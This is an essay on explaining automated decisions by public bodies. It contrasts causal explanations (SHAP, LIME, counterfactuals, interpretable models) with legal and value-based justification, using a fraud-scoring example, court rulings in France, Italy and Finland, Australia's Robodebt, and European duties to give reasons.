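# Explaining Automated Public Decisions: Causal and Value-Based Explanation

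## The decisions at issue and the two kinds of explanation

An automated public decision is a decision that a public body makes about a person with the help of software, such as whether to pay a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud, which applicant gets which university place, or which patient gets priority. The software may make the decision alone or give an official a score or recommendation. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count both arrangements as automated decision-making, provided the official bases the decision at least partly on the software's output. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, reserves its stricter rules for decisions in which no human takes part, which leaves out much of public administration. Most so-called decision tools only make recommendations, as Tajouri, Meinard and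 colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, but the resulting decisions affect the people concerned just as much.

Some of this software applies rules that people wrote. A program that calculates a housing benefit from rent, income and household size does what a clerk with a printed table would do. Parcoursup, the French platform for university admission, matches applicants to courses with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which ensures that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to the matches they received. Such rules can be long and intricate, but somebody chose each of them. Other software derives its rule from past cases. Its builders supply thousands of old files with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. The builders choose the data, the outcome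 to predict and the measure of error, but they don't choose the resulting numbers individually.

Real systems mix these forms. Parcoursup uses a national matching procedure, but some universities assess applicants by hand and others use local algorithms.

### Secrecy and complexity

Secrecy and complexity can each prevent a person from finding out how such a decision was made. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not obtain information on how a system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from an outside supplier and intellectual-property rights protected it. Complexity is an obstacle with a large neural network, which computes its output from so many interacting numbers that even an engineer who has all of them cannot explain, in terms a person could reason with, why one file scored high and another low.

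The distinction between secrecy and complexity matters because they need different remedies. A court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure doesn't make a complex system understandable. A supplier who publishes a million weights has complied with the order but explained very little. Some readers also can't understand code because they lack the training to read it.

Cobbe and colleagues add a less discussed form, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who commissioned, built and used a system did not record their choices because it did not occur to them that anyone would need the record. Neither disclosure nor a better technique for inspecting models helps in this case. Disclosing everything can also fail, because a mass of badly presented documents can hide the relevant one, deliberately or accidentally.

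### One score in a benefits office

An imaginary benefits office scores claims for suspected fraud. A model trained on past investigations gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the office investigates every claim above 0.60. One claimant's file contains an address the claimant never declared, a gap between the income on the form and in the tax records, and a long history of claims without trouble. The claim scores 0.65 and the office opens an investigation. What explains that decision?

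The question may be a request for a causal explanation, which is an account of the inputs and internal steps that led to the output. Or it may be a request for a value-based explanation, which is an account of why the decision is right in terms of the goals, legal standards and trade-offs it serves. Tajouri and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between "explanation" and "justification". They use "explanation" for an account of what happened in the process and "justification" for reasons that the affected person could find reasonable.

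If the model were a short list of points to add up, the office could answer the causal question by showing the list. A model that a person can follow from input to output is called interpretable. When nobody can follow the model, developers use post-hoc explanation, which they construct after the fact by studying how the output responds to the inputs. The best-known techniques are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanation, and they give noticeably different answers about the same claim.

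SHAP presents a score as a sum:

0.30 (base) + 0.25 (undeclared address) + 0.15 (income gap) − 0.05 (long claim history) = 0.65

The base is the model's average output, the best guess about a claim before anyone has looked at the file. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, arrive at the other terms by revealing the inputs one at a time and noting how far each moves the expected score. The difficulty is that the size of the move usually depends on the order. Suppose that the model gives these scores to claimants with the same long history:

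| | Income matches tax records | Income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Address declared | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Undeclared address | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Either irregularity alone raises the score a little, and both together raise it a lot. Suppose also that one claimant in ten has an undeclared address, that one in five has an income gap, that the two are unrelated, and that the long history lowers any score by 0.05. Expected scores are therefore 0.05 higher than the table gives until the history is included. If the address comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.30 to 0.45, a rise of 0.15. If the income gap comes first, the address then raises the expected score from 0.35 to 0.70, a rise of 0.35. SHAP averages the two rises and assigns the address 0.25. The income gap raises the expected score by 0.05 if it comes first and by 0.25 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it 0.15.

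In general, for a model with M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the inputs in S. The formula is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of splitting an output into a sum meets three conditions at once: the shares add up to the actual output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose effect grows in a revised model does not see its share shrink.

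That theorem applies to the exact values, which take a lot of computation. The usual approximations assume that the inputs are statistically independent, and some also assume that the model is linear. Independence is doubtful in a benefits office, because people who take a new job often move house, so their addresses and incomes change together. A calculation that treats the two as unrelated averages over combinations of address and income that hardly any claimants have.

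LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), imitates a model with a simple formula. It generates many altered versions of one case, runs each through the model, and fits a formula with a few terms to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. For the benefits claim, if the original file has weight 1, each version with one irregularity removed has weight ½, and the version with both removed has weight ¼, the best-fitting formula puts 0.30 on the address and 0.22 on the income gap. It returns 0.62 for the actual claim, close to the model's 0.65, but roughly 0.1 for a file with neither irregularity, where the model gives 0.23.

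The imitation is decent near the case and poor further away, which is all that LIME is meant to achieve. But someone has to choose how near is near enough. Cutting the weights of the altered versions to a quarter and a sixteenth raises the figure for the address from 0.30 to 0.33, although the model has not changed. The results also depend on chance, because in practice LIME generates its altered versions at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) draws attention to this sort of uncertainty in LIME's results. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves concede that where a model bends sharply even close to the case, a faithful simple formula may not exist. They propose estimating the misfit and showing it to the user.

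A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, without dividing up the credit for it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank customer who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have secured it. The benefits office could write, "If you had provided a document showing that you left the second address before you claimed, your score would have been 0.26, below the threshold." It finds this figure by running the model again with the address corrected. Subtracting SHAP's 0.25 from 0.65 would give the wrong figure, 0.40, because a SHAP share is an average over the different orders in which the facts could be revealed, and does not measure what happens when one fact changes and the rest stay the same.

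There is usually more than one counterfactual. A payslip that accounts for the income gap would lower the same claim's score to 0.34. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that flips the outcome, but think it is often more helpful to offer several counterfactuals, taking into account what the person can change. A counterfactual can be true of the model whether or not the model is right about the world. In their example, somebody might trust a person for being a Capricorn, and that trust would depend on the birth sign even though the sign is no evidence of honesty. Likewise, the missing document would lower the score whether or not undeclared addresses have much to do with fraud.

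All of these are local explanations, which explain a single output. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. One common version averages the absolute size of each input's SHAP share over all claims to rank the inputs by how much they generally matter. An input's overall rank can differ from its importance in a single case. Claim history might rank first across all the office's claims and still account for only 0.05 of this claimant's score.

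Even a perfect global account of the model would leave out how the model came about. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm recommends rejecting, and divides the process that leads to her rejection into five stages: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the representation of Nora as a set of measured features, and the output for those features. Most technical work on explanation deals with the learned function and the output. Yet the benefits claimant's score of 0.65 also depends on which claims the office investigated in earlier years and on the decision to train the model on confirmed cases. Confirmed fraud is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the office cares about, and it misses any fraud that investigators did not find. These earlier choices are part of the causal explanation, and one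 can also ask whether they were good ones.

### What the office is trying to achieve

The value-based explanation of the same investigation is quite different. Suppose the office pays housing benefit under a statute that reserves it for people whose income and residence meet certain conditions, and that empowers officials to examine a claim when official records contradict it. The office wants the money to reach those people and wants few wrongful payments. It cannot examine every claim, so it examines those that score above 0.60, knowing that perhaps sixty in every hundred of them will turn out to be in order. It accepts this because an investigation causes an honest claimant some paperwork and worry while the payments continue, and because a higher threshold would let more fraud through. The 0.60 threshold implies a cost ratio, the number of needless investigations that the office counts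 as bad as one missed fraud, whether or not anyone has written it down.

If the office instead suspended payments during every investigation, the model, the threshold, the SHAP sum and the counterfactual would all stay the same. But the justification would be seriously weakened, because sixty of every hundred households investigated would be honest and would go without rent money for weeks. No causal explanation of the score, however faithful, would reflect this difference.

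A decision can also be easy to explain causally but lack a legal justification, as happened in French university admissions. Under APB, the platform that Parcoursup replaced in 2018, oversubscribed courses such as medicine, law and psychology often used a lottery to choose between equally qualified applicants. A rejection was easy to explain causally, because the applicant's number had not been drawn. But Tajouri and colleagues recount that in December 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, pointed out that the practice had no legal basis.

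Value-based explanation has two levels. Case reasons connect the facts of one case to the rule or standard the office applied. For example, an office might investigate a claim because its records show a second address that the claimant did not declare, and the statute permits an investigation when records and claim conflict. System-level justification concerns the goals and trade-offs of the whole system and how it distributes benefits and burdens among all claimants. An office could have sound case reasons for every investigation and still run a system that sends investigators overwhelmingly to one part of town.

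Researchers disagree about what makes such an explanation succeed. The computer scientists Hénin and Le Métayer tie justification to an external legal or ethical norm against which one can check the decision. Tajouri and colleagues deny that such a norm is necessary and hold that the aim of a justification is to win the recipient's reasoned agreement. Parcoursup illustrates their concern. Its designers regard it as fully compliant with the law, and rejected applicants mostly do not contest that. They object that a good student deserves a place on the course of his or her choice, and legal compliance does not answer that objection. One may reply that a public body owes people a decision it can defend, even though some of them will reasonably continue to disagree. If agreement were the test, a public body would find it hard to justify any refusal to a determined applicant.

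### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers' older distinction between normative and motivating reasons sharpens this one. A normative reason is a consideration that makes an action right, or at least counts in its favour, whether or not it motivated anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration the person actually acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it and may also be the government's own reason for introducing it. If ministers instead acted because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the normative reason would remain, since children would still benefit, but the motivating reason would be disreputable.

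A causal explanation need not give a motivating reason, which is something a person took to favour an action. The 0.25 for the undeclared address is not a motivating reason, because the model did not take it to favour anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for considerations that explain an action without justifying it or having been anyone's motive, and the terms of a SHAP sum resemble these most closely. Motivating reasons enter an automated decision through people: the managers who bought the system, the analysts who set the threshold at 0.60, and the official who read the score and opened the file. They may have had the statute or a savings target in mind.

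### Who needs an explanation, and for what

People ask for explanations of automated decisions for at least three reasons. They want the system to work reliably, on new cases as well as on those its builders tested. They want to debug it by finding and fixing its faults. And they want democratic accountability, so that the people a public body governs, and the institutions that act for them, can judge the body's decisions and make it answer for them.

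Local causal explanations help engineers debug a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. An engineer in the benefits office would likewise want to know whether the score depends on a quirk of how clerks once filled in a form.

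The official who sees the score only has to decide whether to rely on it in this case. Learning that the undeclared address contributed most may help, because the official can check the file and see that the address belongs to the claimant's mother. The official also needs to know how often similar scores are wrong, which a breakdown of a single score does not show.

Wachter and colleagues list three aims of explanation for the affected person: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would bring a different result in future. A counterfactual serves the third aim best. Contesting a decision usually requires case reasons too, because the claimant has to know which rule the office thinks it applied. In many legal systems, a duty to give reasons also requires public bodies to tell the person concerned the grounds of a decision.

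A court asks whether the decision was lawful. Cobbe and colleagues, who start from English administrative law, observe that in judicial review a decision counts as a process that begins well before the choice is made and extends to its effects. A judge may therefore need records of why the office acquired the system, what data went into it and how officials used its scores. A description of the model alone would omit most of this. Cobbe and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in describing accountability as a relationship between an actor who gives an account and a forum that receives it, discusses it and can impose consequences. The forum may be a court, auditors, elected representatives or the public, and each needs a different account.

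The general public has the least use for the SHAP sum of a stranger's claim. Cobbe and colleagues argue that people care far more about the purposes and outcomes of a decision process than about a model's inner workings, and that it is unclear why the public should have to evaluate the model at all. Voters who want to judge the benefits office would ask how much fraud it stops, how many honest claimants it investigates, who those claimants are, and who decided that the trade-off was worth it.

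## The case for requiring a causal explanation

Many philosophers and computer scientists, and some courts, hold that a public body may act on an output only if someone there can trace how it was produced. On this view, even if the system has a good record of catching fraud and a statute permits investigations, the benefits office may investigate a claimant only if someone there can follow how the claimant's file led to a score of 0.65. Holm (2023) defends the medical version of this position, the Explanation View, under which clinicians who rely on an opaque system must have access to an explanation of why it produced its output. The rival Validation View requires only that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability.

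### What a post-hoc explanation can get wrong

The usual technical defence of this position is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants organisations that make such decisions to use interpretable models instead of opaque ones with post-hoc explanations. Her main argument is that if a post-hoc imitation of a model were perfect, the office could replace the model with it. If the imitation agrees with the model on only 90 per cent of claims, it is wrong about one claim in ten, and the reader usually can't tell which ones.

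Even agreement on the outputs doesn't show that the explanation is right, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Suppose a model flags every claim with an income gap and uses no other information. Half of all claims come from one district, where 80 per cent have an income gap, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. The rule "flag everyone in that district" then matches the model on 85 per cent of claims, although the model has no data on where anyone lives. An office that gave this rule as its explanation would lead claimants to contest the use of their district instead of the income gap.

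Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, a commercial questionnaire that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fit, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her point concerns what ProPublica could infer about the calculation, but a score that ignores race can still burden one group more than another.

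An explanation can also be accurate and nearly useless. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classification, but they don't show how the network uses those parts. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

But her claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes too far, because a description can be incomplete without being false. When the benefits office reruns its model with the address corrected and reports a score of 0.26, the report is exactly true of the model, though it covers only one change. Her objection does hold against explanations meant to identify which inputs drove a score. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) accept this in *Justifiability and AI*, but they don't think interpretable models can be the general remedy. They note that two people refused a loan by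 the same model receive different formulas from LIME, because each formula fits only near one case.

Rudin also has practical objections. Officials often know things that the data leave out, and they can't add these to a score if they don't know what it already includes. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, so the judge has to weigh it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, and if clerks mistype one item in a hundred, the chance of at least one error in 130 items is about 73 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent for a rule with three inputs.

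### How often a simple model does as well

These drawbacks might be worth accepting if opaque models were much more accurate. But Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of earlier claims. Most of a benefits office's data is tabular.

Her main example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its rates of error in both directions are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds such a list by minimising

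(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy that the builder will give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose the best list of three rules misclassifies 34 per cent of cases and the best list of ten misclassifies 30 per cent. With λ at 0.01 the totals are 0.37 and 0.40, and the short list wins. With λ at 0.005 they are 0.355 and 0.35, and the long list wins. So even a builder of interpretable models has to decide how much accuracy readability is worth. The search itself is hard, because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS finds the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

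The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models, though, because COMPAS is secret, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then to explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one of the interpretable models won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

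Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy on a given set of data comes within some small margin of the best. This set is often large, because limited data is often not enough to determine which of many different models is best, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. The imaginary benefits office has one. Among claimants with a long history, only those with both an undeclared address and an income gap score above 0.60. A rule to investigate when both are present would therefore select the same people as the model, and a clerk could apply it by hand.

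But the argument only makes it likely that an equally accurate simple model exists, and Rudin says she suspects, but has not shown, that large Rashomon sets are common. She reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but that is the experience of one researcher, though a very experienced one. Her cases support trying a simple model first on tabular data, but they don't establish how often it will work.

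The evidence is weaker for text and images. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a short list of pixels doesn't explain a classification. Rudin's answer is a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These comparisons are steps in the calculation, so they are not post-hoc. Such networks were nearly as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, the network learns its measure of resemblance from data, so a person can see that two throats count as similar without seeing why. Babic and colleagues, writing eight years later, say that an equally good simple model is hard to find for such data and may not exist in some cases. They think this concern is most pressing for large general-purpose models.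 That matters to public bodies that want software to read letters or summarise case files.

Even when the simple model is less accurate, its defenders can point out that people make the final decision. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that less accurate but interpretable systems may sometimes lead to better results for patients, because opacity prevents clinicians from testing an output against their own knowledge. For example, an opaque model might be right about 90 claims in 100, with officials simply following it. An interpretable model might be right about only 87, but if officials who can read it correct six of its 13 errors and wrongly overrule two correct results, the office gets 91 right. If they corrected only four errors, the office would get 89 right and would have done better with the opaque model. Experiments are needed to find out whether officials are that good at spotting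 errors.

Rudin's proposals for legislation go no further than this evidence supports. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither would stop a public body from using a black box that was more accurate than every interpretable model. Justifying a ban in that case requires an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy.

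### Being right without knowing

Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago will form a true belief about the time, and will have decent evidence for it, since clocks are usually right. Most philosophers would deny that the person knows the time, because the belief is true by luck. They often express this as the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false.

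Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply this to a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable, the doctor has evidence that it is, and the prediction may well be correct. But such systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check the output, and a great deal depends on it. They introduce their own version of the condition, Safety*, which is based on how easily the belief could be false relative to the doctor's perspective. By that test, the doctor doesn't know the patient's risk, even when the prediction is correct.

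The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose a computer fault occasionally attaches one person's tax record to another person's claim. An official who can see that an income gap added to the score can open the record and notice the wrong name. The official couldn't detect the error from the score of 0.65 alone, because a real income gap could produce the same score.

Much of this argument depends on the word "easily". If the fault affects one claim in ten thousand, many people would say that the official's belief could not easily have been false. Others would say that, with somebody's rent at stake, even a small chance of an undetectable error is too much. The argument has more force when the office demands repayment, because it must then assert that this particular person owes money, than when it opens an investigation. An investigation needs only grounds for suspicion, which a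 score with a good record may provide.

*Critical Engagement*, a paper on AI in healthcare, makes a related argument that doesn't rely on a definition of knowledge. It defends transparency, meaning a causal explanation from inputs to outputs, because this lets doctors treat a model somewhat as they would a colleague. They can assess the reasons for a judgement and revise their own, which makes them better at the work over time. A caseworker who receives only scores doesn't get this practice.

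### Who answers for the decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) begin their argument in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with blame. In their example Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April, a Black woman, for a senior post because of her race and gender, and he is plainly to blame. If a fully automated system ranks April last for the same reasons, there may be nobody to blame, because no person excluded her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close it partly because people who can expect blame tend to take more care, and partly out of justice to April.

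Putting Herbert back in charge of the final decision isn't enough, because a person is to blame for something only if he was in a position to understand what he was doing. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition on responsibility. If Herbert follows the ranking and cannot find out what lay behind it, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues argue that he needs an explanation in the form of reasons, which would help him when he disagrees with the system. Suppose Herbert thinks April is the best candidate and the system puts her last. He has to work out whether the system has picked up something he missed or has given weight to something irrelevant, such as her postcode. A statement of the considerations that counted against her would help, because he could compare them with what he knows. A bare ranking or a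 list of ten thousand network weights would not let him do this.

This is close to asking for the system's motivating reasons. A model has none, so the explanation would give the considerations that would have been motivating reasons if a person had made the recommendation on the same basis. Schmidt says in *That wasn't me!* that if recruiters can see that a poor ranking rests on a bad consideration and still follow the ranking, they understand the moral significance of what they are doing and others can hold them accountable.

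One objection is that somebody is always responsible for having built or bought the system. Baum and colleagues answer that nobody may have been able to foresee the discrimination, and that if only the developer is liable, the many organisations that use the product have little incentive to be careful. This reply is more persuasive for private employers than for public bodies, because a court can annul a benefits decision and make the office pay whether or not any individual official deserves blame. But this liability doesn't by itself give the official handling a case a reason to double-check a score.

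Rudin and Baum's group also agree only in part. Explanations in terms of reasons would often be post-hoc, so Rudin's objection would apply to them. If the explanation cites a lack of experience when April's ranking actually depended on her postcode, Herbert will approve a discriminatory decision in good faith, and the responsibility gap will remain even though the paperwork looks complete. The argument from responsibility therefore requires explanations that are faithful as well as readable, and interpretable models are the surest way to get them.

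### Legal versions of the requirement

Finnish law contains a strict form of the requirement. Since May 2023, the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to automate a decision only if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered whatever does. The outcome must follow from processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance on the basis of the law. These conditions allow a housing benefit to be calculated automatically from rent and income, but they rule out a model that derives its own rule from old files, however accurate it is.

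The French Constitutional Council considered the question in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, on a bill that allowed administrations to take some individual decisions solely by algorithm. The challengers argued that a self-learning algorithm keeps changing its rules, so the administration would no longer know which rules it was applying. The Council upheld the provision on conditions. Whoever is responsible for the processing must keep control of the algorithm and its changes, so as to be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied in their case. An algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without that control and validation, or if a protected secret prevents the administration from disclosing its operating principles.

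Monterossi, in *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency*, reads the decision as excluding any algorithm whose workings the responsible person cannot understand. That is somewhat broader than the ban on self-revision. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze does not revise itself, but it would more likely fail the other condition, because nobody could explain its result in detail.

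In Italy, an algorithm assigned newly hired teachers to schools across the country and was supposed to satisfy their preferences in order of merit. Instead, it sent highly ranked teachers far from home to teach subjects and levels they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearby. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, called the results illogical and irrational and ordered a reassignment. The court thought the state should encourage automation for standardised procedures, but it required that the algorithm be "knowable" and that a judge be able to review it fully. The authority also had to explain which legal rule the formula expressed, not just provide the formula. As Monterossi reports, the court held that it was enough to invalidate the procedure that no one could understand how the posts had been assigned. The ruling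 is almost a pure example of the case for requiring a causal explanation, although the teachers could also show that the results broke the law.

The regional administrative court in Rome is stricter and insists that a human official direct the procedure throughout. Monterossi thinks the two courts are closer than they look. The Council of State also wants human judgement, but at the stage when people design the rule, which has to cover even improbable cases because the machine cannot exercise discretion. The Finnish statute works similarly.

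All three legal systems are strictest where the machine decides alone. The French ban applies to an algorithm that is the sole basis of a decision, so a fraud score that an official considers along with the file can fall outside it. This is a large exception, since most systems in public administration only make recommendations. The arguments from knowledge and responsibility do not support it, because an official who cannot interpret a score is in no better position when he makes the final decision himself.

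### Robodebt, a readable rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is evidence against the idea that traceability protects people. It used no machine learning, and its calculation was easy to follow. The government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with annual figures from the tax office. Where the two didn't match, it asked people to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't, it spread the annual figure evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, recalculated their benefits, and demanded repayment of the difference.

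By law, however, these benefits depended on the income of each fortnight. For example, somebody might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then spend 13 fortnights unemployed on benefits. To keep the numbers simple, this example assumes that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
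|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual income | not claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | A$50 |

The person correctly received A$500 a fortnight and owes nothing. Averaging makes A$450 of each payment look like an overpayment, which adds up to a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The same calculation would have been correct for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the method went wrong for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

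In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged figure was not an adequate basis for concluding that one of these claimants, Deanna Amato, owed money. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the legal problem as early as 2014.

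Defenders of the requirement reply that they claimed only that readability is necessary, and that a readable rule can still be bad or unlawful. They can add that readability helped to expose this one. From 2017 onwards, members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals rejected debts based on averaging, because they could see that an annual total doesn't show a person's income in a particular fortnight. If a neural network had produced the same debts, the government could have defended them as the findings of a sophisticated system, and critics would have had more trouble showing what was wrong. Still, a readable rule doesn't oblige anyone in power to listen to its critics, and the scheme continued for more than two years after those rulings.

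It is less clear whether the condition is strictly necessary. A claimant who had kept her payslips could show that her own debt was false without knowing about averaging, and an auditor with a few hundred sets of payslips could have shown that the scheme was unreliable. But neither could have shown from payslips alone that every debt based only on an averaged figure lacked a legal basis, including the debts of people who had thrown their payslips away.

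## The case for giving legal reasons for each decision

Robodebt's demands were easy to trace but had no legal basis. Some lawyers think an explanation of a decision only has to connect the facts of the case to the law. On their view, a public body has explained a decision once it has given sound case reasons, whether a clerk, a printed table or a neural network produced the result.

*What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter by two legal scholars and a computer scientist in Copenhagen, defends giving legal reasons for each decision. It mainly concerns decisions, such as those on benefit claims, land-use cases and consumer complaints, that officials prepare in writing and in large numbers, using earlier decisions as a guide. The scholars see no need for a special standard of explanation for computers and want authorities to meet the one that administrative law already sets for human staff.

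### The refusal of Parent A

Danish municipalities compensate parents for lost earnings if they care at home for a child under 18 with a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". The child's condition must make home care necessary, and it must be most expedient for the mother or father to provide it. The Copenhagen scholars imagine Parent A, whose claim the municipality rejects because her child's illness is not serious under the statute.

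Her letter should name the legal provision, set out the facts that mattered, and show how the municipality applied the provision to those facts. The last part is the hardest. If the municipality compared the child's symptoms with a checklist, or the diagnosis with an official list, it has to explain how this illness differs from those that qualify.

Suppose the child has asthma. A usable letter would state that the municipality treats asthma as serious when it leads to repeated hospital stays, and that the medical file records only one stay in two years. Parent A can then send evidence of three more stays, or argue that hospital stays are too narrow a test of seriousness. She might also argue that asthma is chronic, and that the statute, at least in its English translation, seems to list chronic illness as an alternative to serious illness. A court could rule on any of these points.

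None of them requires her to know what happened in the caseworker's brain. As *What's in the Box?* points out, no authority has to describe its employees' neural activity or include their psychological profiles with a refusal. If a model was involved, a list of its weights would be equally useless to Parent A. A causal explanation like this can be completely accurate and still fail to connect the decision to the statute. Once she knows how the authority connected the two, she can contest the decision without the causal explanation.

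A SHAP sum would be more helpful than the weights, since it might show that the number of hospital stays lowered her score by 0.20. But she wouldn't learn from it what counts as serious in law, or whether three more stays would have been enough. The scholars make an exception for software into which programmers have written the legal rule. In that case, the steps of the calculation are also the steps of the legal argument, so one document can serve as both kinds of explanation.

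Not everyone thinks the two kinds are so easy to separate. Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, counts opacity among the features of algorithmic decision-making that undermine the duty to give reasons. How much it does so depends largely on what evidence the official has besides the model's output. If the medical file supports the refusal on its own, the official can write Parent A's letter from the file, and the model's opacity does her little harm. But if the only evidence against her is a low score, the official has no fact to put in the letter. The same applies to the benefits office's fraud scores. The office can cite an undeclared address as a ground for stopping a payment, but a claimant could not answer a score of 0.65.

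### What the law requires

The duty to give reasons takes different forms in Europe, which *What’s in the Box?* compares.

| | Source of the duty | What the public body must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Act on Public Administration | Grounds that cover the whole decision, with details specific to the case |
| Germany | Administrative procedure code of 1976 | The essential factual and legal reasons for any written or electronic decision |
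| France | A 1979 statute and a 2016 code | A written statement of the considerations of law and fact |
| United Kingdom | Many specific statutes, and case law | Reasons adequate for a meaningful appeal |
| European Union | Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 41 | The considerations of fact and law that determined the decision |

The gaps in the duty to give reasons are smaller than they look. The French constitution requires reasons only for punitive sanctions, but the statute and the code require them much more widely. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, confirmed that the United Kingdom had no general duty to give reasons. But later research found that in most challenges to decisions, a specific statute had required the decision-maker to give them.

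All of these legal systems require an authority to state at least the relevant facts, the legal grounds and the link between them, in enough detail for the person to challenge the decision and for a court to review it. None requires a full account of how the decision-maker, human or machine, arrived at the result. An authority has to explain more when a decision affects somebody's life more severely, and when the law leaves the authority more discretion. If Parent A had merely forgotten to enclose a doctor's certificate, one standard sentence would be enough, but a refusal that depends on an open-ended word such as "serious" needs a fuller explanation.

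The duty to give reasons attaches to the decision, so it applies even if legislators don't mention AI. Wang (2026) reaches this conclusion about China in *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence*. China's licensing statute does not yet explicitly cover AI-assisted decisions, but an agency that refuses a licence must still explain why and tell the applicant how to appeal.

The EU duty to give reasons covers only acts with legal consequences, so it can miss a good deal of automation. Opening a benefits investigation may not count as such an act, and the claimant may never receive reasons unless the benefits office later stops a payment or demands money back. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* argues more generally that controls on public power developed around human decision-makers, and that automating even part of a decision strains them.

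### The administrative Turing test

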